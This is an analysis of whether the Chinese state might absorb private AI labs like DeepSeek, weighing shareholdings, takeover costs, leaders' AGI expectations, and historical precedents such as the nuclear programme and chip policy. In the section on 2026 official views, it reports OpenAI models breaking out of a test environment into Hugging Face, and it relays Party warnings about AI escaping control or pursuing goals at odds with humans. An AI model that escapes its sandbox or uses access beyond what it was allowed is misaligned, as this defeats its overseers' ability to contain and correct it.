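The state's share of the labs themselves is far lower than these figures, at most a few per cent in DeepSeek's case. The figures are for committed capital, which normally means money that investors have promised to funds. They show where the funds' money comes from, but the managers who choose the companies may be private. The figures also cover the whole market, not just AI, and would exclude money invested outside the funds, such as Liang's 20 billion yuan.

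A shortage of venture capital does not explain the deals of 2026, though it explains the city money that went to Z.ai in 2025 quite well. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in July and raised $3.5 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round because demand was so strong. Neither company needed the state's money, even though Beijing was telling AI firms to refuse American investment (Dina, 2026, *General Atlantic eyes China's Kling AI in $2bn round*). The deals also do not fit Xi Jinping's advice to investors, in a speech that July, to invest early and in small companies.

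A more likely explanation is that both sides benefit from the state being a shareholder. The labs get a sign of official favour, which should help when they need a permit or a data centre. The state funds get a share in the country's most sought-after companies, and the returns have been good so far. At the November valuation, the AI fund's DeepSeek stake was worth about 1.4 billion yuan, about 45% more than the fund had paid five months earlier.

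The best evidence for the more ominous reading is how quickly the state's stake in DeepSeek grew between the two rounds. A stock-market listing would also let state funds buy more shares without Liang's consent. But if Beijing had wanted a large stake, DeepSeek's first outside round was the obvious moment to insist on one, and the AI fund got only 2% of it. The fund's entire 60 billion yuan would now buy less than 10% of DeepSeek. Small stakes do not have to grow either, since the state is not known to have added to its 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary in more than five years. If Beijing did decide to buy a lab outright, already owning a few per cent would hardly make it easier.

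The shareholdings are therefore weak evidence that absorption is coming. Special rights, such as a state veto or a reserved board seat, would be much stronger evidence than another few per cent of the shares. DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, for which it aimed to file by the end of 2026, may reveal whether any such rights exist. Chinese regulators generally expect companies to cancel investors' buy-back rights before they list, and the prospectus has to describe any special voting arrangements that remain.

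## What a takeover would cost Beijing

At the November valuation, buying all of DeepSeek would cost about 615 billion yuan, roughly a third of China's official 2025 defence budget. Beijing could afford that, but it would have more trouble replacing the researchers, competitors, customers and investors that a takeover might drive away. Some of these losses would depend on whether Beijing took over one lab or all of them.

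### Researchers

The best-paid AI specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The chairmen of big central state enterprises earn roughly 1 million, under a pay cap that doesn't cover engineers. Paying 300 researchers the top private rate would cost 6 billion yuan a year, a tenth of the state AI fund. The state could therefore match private salaries if it were willing to pay an engineer about 20 times as much as the chairman.

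Share options are a harder problem. DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees and has granted options to the important and long-serving ones, according to PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026). Many researchers would be rich enough to leave if the state paid these out in full, but cancelling the options would make them angry enough to quit. Private buyers usually solve this by spreading the payments over several years, and a state buyer could do the same.

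Working conditions would probably change too. PEdaily reports that Liang's research team has two levels, Liang and everyone else, and no clocking in, overtime or formal performance targets. Liang reasons that people rarely do more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired researchers waste compute. The Cairo Review warns that a lab that answers mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. This is untested because nobody has nationalised a frontier lab, but Chinese leaders have a related worry about state research. Ben Murphy explains in DigiChina's forum that state universities and institutes make a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that companies often fail to put them to use. That worry is behind the five-year plan's promise of more freedom for leading companies.

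Chinese AI researchers readily change jobs. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model team, Seed, within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Between November 2025 and April 2026, at least four well-known researchers left DeepSeek for other Chinese companies, months after staff there began handing in their passports. Few departures have become public since DeepSeek's first funding round. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors this year that keeping the team stable was the biggest risk on the way to AGI, and that he would not compromise on it.

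If Beijing took over only DeepSeek, unhappy staff could go to half a dozen rivals. If it took over every lab, they would have nowhere comparable to go, but Beijing would also risk losing the benefits of competition between labs.

Patriotism might keep some of them from leaving. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. But its main example, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin, turned down American options because he wanted to start his own company, which a state lab could not have offered him. The supply of new researchers gives Beijing a better reason to be relaxed. Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) describes a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, which found that China now produces frontier researchers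 who have never trained or worked abroad. Still, bright graduates are poor substitutes for people who have already run large training projects.

### Competition between labs

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%. Lin (2026) concludes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. The government wants AI in every factory and hospital, so it benefits greatly from cheap models, at no cost to itself.

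Competition also means more attempts at the same problem. If each of seven labs had an independent 20% chance of finding an important new training method in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. To match that, a merged lab would have to be almost four times as likely to succeed as any one of the seven. The labs' chances are not really independent, because they copy one another. A merged lab could also run several teams, but one chief scientist would decide which ideas got the chips.

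State ownership alone would not end competition. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are all state-owned and compete for the same phone customers. Consolidation is the bigger threat to competition, and a state that owns several rivals is tempted to merge them. In 2015 Beijing combined its two big train makers into one company, CRRC, after they had undercut each other on foreign contracts.

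Beijing might be glad to see some of the competition go. Chinese commentators call it involution, a contest that exhausts everyone without producing a winner. Lin describes price wars that destroyed profits across the industry and gutted mid-sized developers. The field is also narrowing without any state order. A recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews estimates that about a dozen companies can still sustain heavy spending on training new base models. But a dozen companies provide far more competition than one would, and the price cuts of 2026 suggest that the survivors still compete hard.

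### Foreign customers

The labs differ greatly in how much foreign business they could lose. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, according to its listing prospectus. A takeover of the whole Alibaba group would also endanger its foreign shopping and cloud businesses.

A foreign company that uses a Chinese lab's online service sends it prompts, which may contain business secrets. If the Chinese state owned the lab, the customer's lawyers could easily argue for switching providers. According to the Cairo Review, American restrictions on models such as Fable 5 make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because users expect fewer sudden government interventions. Direct state command of the labs would also weaken that advantage, at least for future models.

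Foreign governments already restrict China's private labs, though. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, more than a year before any state fund held shares in it. The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, though the company still listed in Hong Kong a year later. Private ownership did not prevent these restrictions, so Beijing may think it has little left to lose with foreign governments. It would mainly risk losing the private customers who have so far ignored the warnings.

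### City governments

According to Lin, more than 30 provincial-level governments back their own choice of AI companies, sometimes ones based in another province. Anhui's AI plan gives regional competition, not national security, as the reason for its investments. A city helps its lab with money, land and electricity because it hopes for jobs, tax revenue and recognition from Beijing. If a central state enterprise took over the lab, the city would have less reason to help, and other cities would be more hesitant to support new labs.

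This drawback is the easiest for Beijing to accept. City leaders depend on the Party for their careers and cannot block a takeover. Beijing could also leave the lab where it is and give the city a stake, as it did with COMAC, the state aircraft maker based in Shanghai. Much of cities' AI spending is also wasteful from a national point of view. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centres with little regard for demand or the power supply. The current five-year plan gives central planners more say over where data centres are built, so Beijing is already overruling cities on AI spending.

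Local government money may even hold back other businesses. Isabelle Zhang (2025), who studied government venture funds in 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, found that they raised early-stage investment but appeared to discourage entrepreneurship overall, because so much capital went into the industries that officials favoured. If a city lost its champion, the country as a whole might therefore lose much less than the city would.

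### Investors and future founders

Beijing has frightened its entrepreneurs before. Between late 2020 and 2022 it stopped the listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power and fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan over its handling of data. Even at the height of the crackdown, it did not nationalise any of the big platforms. It then tried to regain the private sector's confidence. In July 2023 the Party and the State Council issued joint opinions that promised private firms equal treatment and protection of their property. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng. The Private Economy Promotion Law passed that April, and the NDRC later described it in a notice as a landmark step in carrying out what Xi had told them. Beijing was evidently willing to accept heavy losses for about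 two years when it thought private companies had grown too powerful, and it has spent longer than that trying to repair the damage.

Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, measured part of the damage by studying the platform antitrust rules that took effect in February 2021. They compared 41 industries closely tied to the big platforms with 127 that were not. Monthly investments in the closely tied industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Other parts of the crackdown hit the same industries at the same time, so the rules may not explain the whole decline. Investors mostly became more cautious rather than moving their money abroad. Founders who still started companies tended to avoid business models like those of the platforms. After a lab takeover, the equivalent would be for founders to build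 applications instead of frontier models, and Beijing would get fewer labs like DeepSeek.

Manus's recovery suggests that investors can tolerate a lot of state intervention. Less than six months after Beijing ordered Meta to give up the company, Manus's October funding round valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). By then the founders were free to leave China again. But they had kept their company, and nobody had lost heavily, because the original investors had already profited from the sale to Meta and Chinese investors bought the shares back from Meta.

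Investors would probably accept a takeover at a fair price, especially since state-affiliated funds already supply most of the capital in China's private-equity market. Founders would find it harder to accept, because they would lose control of the company whatever the price. The damage to investor confidence would therefore depend mostly on compensation, but a takeover would discourage entrepreneurship even if Beijing paid generously.

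### What the Private Economy Promotion Law promises

The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025, is China's first national law devoted to private business. It gives private firms the same legal status as other companies and protects their property and their freedom to run their own business. If the state expropriates or requisitions property in the public interest, it must follow legal procedures and pay fair and reasonable compensation. Firms may challenge compulsory measures in court, and officials who take property illegally face discipline.

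These promises would make a takeover slower and more expensive but would not forbid it. The article on expropriation requires another law to authorise the taking. China has laws for taking land and for requisitioning goods in an emergency, but none written for taking over an AI company. The national legislature could pass one quickly. Beijing could also press the founder to sell, which would leave no expropriation to challenge.

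Beijing could destroy a lab's commercial value without owing its shareholders anything. Horsley (2025) points out in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* that the law offers no compensation for general policy changes, such as the 2021 order that made tutoring companies non-profit. Foreign investors have somewhat better protection, since China has promised in more than 150 investment agreements to compensate them for indirect expropriation.

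The courts would be little help to a founder. Horsley notes that private firms rarely sue their regulators because they need to stay on good terms with them. Chinese courts do not hear administrative cases about acts of national defence, and Beijing might well describe an AGI project as one. They also do not normally hear cases against Party organs, such as the Central Science and Technology Commission. The law also requires private firms to support the Party's leadership, and Shanghai Municipality (2026) repeats this duty in its own regulation.

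The private economy promotion law is more useful against local officials who invent fines or break contracts. It barely addresses what the Party's top leaders may do, and they control the legislature that could amend it. Its value to a lab is mainly political. Beijing passed it to reassure entrepreneurs, and in Brookings' *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025), Horsley cites a survey in which private firms named inconsistent policy as their greatest concern about the business environment. Seizing DeepSeek, the country's most admired start-up, soon afterwards would confirm their fears. The law also supports private companies in leading major national research projects, so Beijing can give DeepSeek a state mission without changing its ownership.

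### How the costs change as AGI nears

A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would care far more about controlling the technology than about losses that take years to arrive, such as fewer start-ups in the 2030s, lower foreign sales and a disappointed city government. The purchase price would probably rise, as DeepSeek's did by three-quarters between its two funding rounds, partly because of the cash investors put in. But a higher price would hardly deter such a government.

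Disruption, on the other hand, would become more harmful. If a takeover delayed Chinese labs by three months while staff argued over pay and moved to new systems, their six-to-nine-month lag behind the American frontier would grow by a third to a half. They might make up the time later in an ordinary year, but they might not be able to if AGI were close.

The value of keeping researchers happy may rise and then fall. While people still direct most of the research, losing a few dozen of the best could ruin a project. The Cairo Review reports that leading American labs think models that can improve themselves may be near. Once models could do most of the research, chips and weights would matter more than staff, and resignations would do Beijing less harm. Competition between labs would also be less useful once everyone knew which methods worked.

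A takeover would therefore do the most harm to the research shortly before AI could do that research by itself, which is also when Beijing would be under the most pressure to act. A takeover years earlier would leave time to recover, but Beijing would lose foreign customers and start-ups that it still expected to need.

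## Whether China's leaders expect AGI soon

A government that thought AGI was decades away, or no more important than electric cars, would have little reason to take over AI labs because of it. Leaders who expected AGI by 2028 would have to decide soon whether they could accept the disruption of a takeover, while those who expected it in 2040 could wait and lose little.

Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi Jinping expects AGI soon, and no public document commits him to a date. Analysts infer his views from speeches, plans and spending, and they disagree, partly because the Chinese term for AGI has two meanings.

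### "General AI"

Chinese texts write AGI as 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". The phrase can refer to a machine that thinks as well as a person does, or to any software that does many different jobs, unlike a program that only recognises faces.

The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, first used the term 通用人工智能 in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when it called for developing the technology and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. A couple of months later, according to ChinaTalk, the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published an article explaining the term. The newspaper's article contrasted it with specialised AI and described systems that can handle several tasks, which points to the weaker meaning.

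The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and running to 2030, is harder to interpret. It tells researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, and the next sentence promotes 通用大模型, general-purpose large models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that the plan treats these as separate tracks, so readers can no longer safely take the first term to mean general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum on the plan, prefers to translate it as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions based on human-like intelligence. Qian's reading seems better, because China already has general-purpose models and it would be odd to tell researchers to look for a path to them.

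At least one Party outlet has since used the phrase in its stronger sense. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary published on the website of the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, relays Elon Musk's warning that AI may escape human control once 通用人工智能 exists. The phrase here seems to mean something more powerful than a chatbot that can also write code.

### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

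*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) makes the fullest case that Beijing takes AGI seriously. Johnson traces the goal to the government's 2017 AI plan, which lists "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as a research subject. In October 2018 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to venture into the field's uncharted zones (无人区). Xi did not mention AGI, but Johnson thinks Xi's instructions presupposed it.

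Local governments were more explicit. In 2020 Beijing's city government, with support from two national ministries, set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, build open training datasets and explore "new paths" to general AI (通用人工智能), including systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025. The same month Xi told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI+ plan for putting AI to work across the economy, which Johnson reads as making AGI a national goal.

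The city programmes are the strongest evidence here because they name AGI as a goal and fund institutes to pursue it. But they show what city leaders thought would win favour or investment, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that their details mostly concern healthcare, government services and self-driving cars. Xi's 2018 remarks could apply to any ambitious research programme.

The AI+ plan is much weaker evidence. None of the passages Johnson quotes from it contains the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the Five-Year Plan, published seven months later, as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The AI+ plan's main targets are for adoption of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Johnson describes such uses as "applied AGI", a label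 broad enough to count widespread adoption of chatbots as pursuing AGI.

Johnson is right, though, that a government can spread today's AI and pursue AGI at the same time. Factories and hospitals supply revenue and data that help labs build better models. The AI+ plan therefore doesn't settle whether Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

The leaders' meetings with Liang Wenfeng are also ambiguous. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. According to ChinaTalk, he and Li supposedly discussed the government's annual work report. The final report called for "the extensive application of large AI models", along with AI-enabled phones and computers. At the meeting with Xi, hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. Beijing clearly valued DeepSeek, but there is no sign that it adopted Liang's goal of building AGI.

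The Politburo has at least heard from a scientist who takes AGI seriously. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed its April 2025 session, which Xi chaired. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI requires a machine that can process data, sense and act on its surroundings, and adjust to them, including to the people there. If the leaders accepted his account, they may expect AGI to need capable robots as well as better language models. Developing both would probably take longer than improving language models alone.

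### The case that it has other priorities

The Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's forum. A contributor to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The 2026 work report, which sets the government's tasks for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal that can wait while they put other kinds of AI to use.

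China's spending fits her reading. Beijing has announced no central AGI budget or project, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic finds the closest programmes small or unfocused. A national AI "megaproject" under the 2017 plan spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. An MIIT funding round that named 通用人工智能 listed AGI alongside the metaverse and aimed for data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, about 1% of a large American cluster at the time. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years, but that money also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. The state AI fund's slow spending does not suggest much hurry either.

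Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also questioned whether the top leaders want AGI as Americans usually define it.

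ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. The Skeptic took low valuations as evidence that Chinese investors did not believe in AGI, since no major start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. That evidence is now out of date, because by July 2026 Z.ai alone was worth about 20 times that much. The Skeptic's argument about government has held up better. ChinaTalk said it might reconsider if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their public tone. Beijing's tone did change in 2026, as its statements on risk show, but it has not visibly concentrated chips or researchers in one project.

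Beijing's restraint may also reflect self-interest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to AGI. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to prefer competing on cheap models, wide adoption and robots, where China's factories help. Qian similarly argues that a shortage of chips encourages researchers to adopt theories of AGI in which chips matter less. If Beijing's doubts are partly a matter of convenience, they could fade as Chinese chips improve.

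### What the labs believe

Lab leaders talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. Liang has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate quotes him as saying that the best AI at the time was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

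By late 2026 some lab leaders were also discussing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that produces a better system, which then does the same. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, calls it "a very plain idea" and that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". According to the post, Chinese AI companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu would be an exception.

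Many Chinese scientists imagine a slower route to AGI than the one American labs describe. Qian found that they often want AI to learn by acting in the physical world through robots, while American labs hope to speed up progress mainly by automating programming and research. But Chinese labs are automating programming too. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, without presenting this as a step towards AGI. A lab could therefore get close to self-improving AI while still talking publicly about useful products.

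Founders' claims about AGI deserve some skepticism because they help attract investors and recruits. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, for example, described his path to self-improving AI in an interview just before the company went public. Founders may be more careful with officials, because convincing Beijing that AGI was two years away might win a lab more chips but would also give the state its best reason to take the lab over.

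### Did the American models of 2026 change official views?

Chinese leaders became more worried about AI in 2026, starting before Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April. In a speech on 20 January, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" (OODA Loop, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). He also warned a Politburo session that month about losing control of future technologies in general. In February a People's Daily commentator interviewed the scientist Zeng Yi about why superintelligence should put safety first (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026).

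The warnings grew stronger in the summer. On 8 July Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) calls this a shift from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong. On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi asked how people could get along with thinking machines and warned of loss of control (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts that it shows concern about AI with the wrong goals, the problem that worries Western safety researchers most. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu suggests that Beijing took the risks more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

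In mid-July, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in gave Party writers a vivid example, though it came too late to explain Xi's speech of 8 July. Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong called the danger real but blamed American policy for leaving too much to the market, and recommended better rules while rejecting a halt to development.

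The strongest official language came in mid-November, days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs, the journal Qiushi warned that in a 智能爆发, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. That phrase is also ambiguous. It can mean an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, or a looser "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the warning may have been only the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing down.

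Officials can fear losing control of AI without expecting AGI soon. An official could worry about today's agents breaking into computers and still think human-level AI was 20 years away. Some Party writing from the same months even argues against seeing AI as anything like a mind. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in another Party journal, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) calls AI a new kind of "production tool" and warns that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgement (战略误判).

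Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖, 2026), who heads a state think tank, comes closer to the American view in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*. He wrote in Qiushi in May that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化). But he bases this on developers now updating top models every few weeks, not on models designing their successors. He also says that leading Chinese teams can often catch up on key technologies within one or two of these update cycles. If Beijing believes that, it can tolerate falling a few months behind and has little reason to take over labs to prevent it.

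### How much the documents can show

Plans and speeches are much better evidence of what Beijing wants ministries, cities and companies to work on than of how likely its leaders think AGI is. Officials may also avoid discussing AGI so as not to alarm Washington, as ChinaTalk's Believer argues. Public plans would omit a secret AGI project, but a frontier-scale project would probably need researchers from the known labs, and people would notice their absence.

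On this evidence, Xi probably regards AGI as a real possibility but is not planning on it arriving before 2030. He could change his mind quickly if a Chinese lab showed him a system that could do most of its own research. For now, expectations of AGI give Beijing only a weak reason to absorb a lab. A mention of AGI in the next work report, due in March 2027, would be a stronger sign than the line in the Five-Year Plan, because officials would have to act on it within the year.

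## The nuclear and satellite programme as a model for a national AI project

China built its fission and hydrogen bombs, guided missiles and first satellite under a single command, in a programme that officials still hold up as a model. They call it "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), counting the nuclear weapons as one "bomb" and the missile as the other because Chinese uses the character 弹 for both bombs and missiles. An AGI project run the same way would have one goal, one chain of command and first claim on the country's talent. But in the 1960s the state already owned every laboratory and factory it needed, so the programme shows little about how Beijing would treat private companies. Beijing's recent effort to make advanced chips is a better guide.

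### One commission over every ministry

Mao Zedong approved the bomb project in January 1955. The Soviet Union trained Chinese scientists, helped build the main sites and promised a prototype bomb, but withdrew that promise in 1959. By 1961 a famine had killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people, and some officials questioned whether to continue the project. Mao decided to continue even if it meant extreme poverty, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018).

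The Party then took what the project lacked from other parts of the state. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) assigned the nuclear ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, and 78 lower-ranking officials, all to arrive before October. The coal ministry had to hand over an experienced shaft-digging team, the trade unions a large sanatorium, and the health ministry about 50 doctors and medical researchers. The nuclear ministry took over a few factories outright. Others stayed where they were but had to fill its orders first, so even in a state-owned economy, the project often got priority over a factory's other work without taking control of the factory.

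In November 1962 the leadership put a 15-member special commission in charge, made up of Premier Zhou Enlai as chair, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. The commission directed research and production, made ministries cooperate, checked their progress and moved people, materials and money between them, according to the historian Chen Yue's *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (2025). More than 30 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took on over 300 research tasks. Enriching the uranium alone involved more than 20 national departments and 900 factories, according to The World of Chinese (2015). Chen adds that work on nuclear power, medicine and farming stopped or shrank as soon as the weapons effort began in earnest.

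Zhou allowed only eight people to know the date of the first test. In messages, the bomb was called "Miss Qiu", the test tower her dressing table and the detonator her braid, according to an extract from Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese strategy, published in ThePrint as *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*. China exploded the bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years after the commission's creation. It tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967 and launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970.

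The hydrogen bomb is the closer parallel to AGI, because nobody in China knew how to build one. Hui Zhang (2024) describes the search in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*. In December 1960 the nuclear ministry set up a small theory group, which grew to nearly 40 people, at a separate institute to avoid distracting the fission bomb team. In 1963 a second group, inside the weapons institute, started from a Soviet design that alternated layers of fission and fusion fuel, and concluded after about a year that it was a dead end. Researchers borrowed every foreign newspaper in the Beijing library, back to 1945, and found one sentence about Edward Teller's "brilliant idea", with no hint of what it was.

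The ministry merged the two groups in January 1965, under pressure from Mao and Zhou to go faster. Over the next few months, the merged team ruled out one of its two main designs and found that the other still fell far short. Yu Min, a physicist from the smaller group, led the breakthrough in Shanghai that autumn. The merger gave Yu more colleagues and computing time, but he had spent the previous four years in a team that was free to pursue its own ideas. If the ministry had put everyone on the Soviet design in 1961, that team might not have done its independent work.

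Nobody outside China knew what all this cost. Barnett (1966), in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, priced each facility at the cost of an American equivalent and estimated a total of $2.5 billion up to the first test. Other estimates he collected started at about $250 million, and a later Western figure in Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* is $4.1 billion. Barnett calculated that for about the price of the bomb, China could have built 38 new fertiliser plants, enough to meet its entire need for fertiliser on the lowest estimate.

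Barnett's figures indicate that the nuclear programme used about 1.1% of China's annual output by 1964. The same share of China's economy today would be roughly 1.5 trillion yuan a year, 25 times the entire capital of the state AI fund.

### The new-type whole-nation system

The Party's current term for concentrating resources on a technology is the "new-type whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The old whole-nation system built the bomb, and Chinese officials also use the phrase for their state-run Olympic training. Groenewegen-Lau (2024) explains in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* that the new version became prominent after a Party plenum in 2019, when American restrictions on Chinese technology were tightening. According to Asia Times, a reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a document in September 2022 on using the system to develop high technology.

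The new system adds a role for markets. Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Technology Times that the old system centred on government plans, while the new one belongs to a socialist market economy. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said in the same article that the new system would combine market mechanisms with state guidance. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* reports that, in the Party's account, companies help to shape the projects as well as carry them out. But Groenewegen-Lau finds large private companies strikingly absent from the long-term vision in Chinese policy debates, and thinks the system gives too much of the organising to conservative bodies such as state enterprises and old research institutes.

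In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee the system, and cut back the science ministry, which became the commission's support staff. Naughton (2023) describes this as Xi imposing central direction, with more weight on security, after several years of experiments from below. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier close to Xi, heads the commission. Groenewegen-Lau compares it to Zhou's, but Zhou could move an engineer from one ministry to another by decree. Ding can do something similar within state institutes and enterprises, but to move an engineer out of Alibaba he would have to offer money or put pressure on the company.

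A typical project starts when the Party leadership names a field in a congress report or five-year plan. The commission turns that priority into a strategy, and one organisation takes the lead. The lead organisation need not be a ministry. A military research body supervised the BeiDou navigation satellites, a state-affiliated think tank oversaw the 5G programme, and a state company ran the C919 airliner. The government and industry often publish a list of specific problems and let research teams compete to solve them, a method called "unveiling the list" (揭榜挂帅). Ministries, state funds and banks supply the money. Officials judge the results partly by whether the product works in use, and they treat export sales as a national achievement.

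In practice the system has had far too many priorities to resemble the bomb project. The government had 16 megaprojects for 2006 to 2020, announced another 15 in 2016 and added AI a year later. The plan that should have set out their successors up to 2035 never appeared. Groenewegen-Lau cites a count of around 50 technologies that the state wanted to master, and found no clear order of priority in research funding, investment or patents. Zhou's commission, by contrast, decided at its second meeting to put the atomic bomb first.

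### Chips as the test case

Semiconductors come closest to being a real priority. The Big Fund, the state's main chip investor, has raised about 687 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014, more than 11 times the capital of the AI fund. TechNode (2022) describes the Big Fund as run on market lines. Its best-known successes are SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory-chip maker YMTC.

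The fund's early results were poor for the money. Local companies' share of China's chip market rose only from 15.1% to 15.7% in its first five years, the South China Morning Post reported. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group the fund had backed, ran up more than 200 billion yuan of debt and had to restructure. A corruption investigation that began in 2022 brought down several of the fund's managers. The fund has since become more cautious and is selling some of its early holdings, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. These sales suggest that the fund is not preparing to nationalise the chip industry.

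The state did take over one chip venture, Wuhan Hongxin. The $18.5 billion joint venture with the city's government had promised advanced chips but ran out of cash without processing a single wafer, eeNews Europe reported. In November 2020 a district government took full control, and about three months later the remaining staff were told to leave. The takeover cleaned up a failed venture and produced no chips.

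Coordination by Huawei has worked better. Huawei is a private company, formally owned by its employees. American sanctions have cut it off from foreign chips and tools since 2019, and it has responded by organising much of the domestic supply chain. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei backing companies that make parts for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC.

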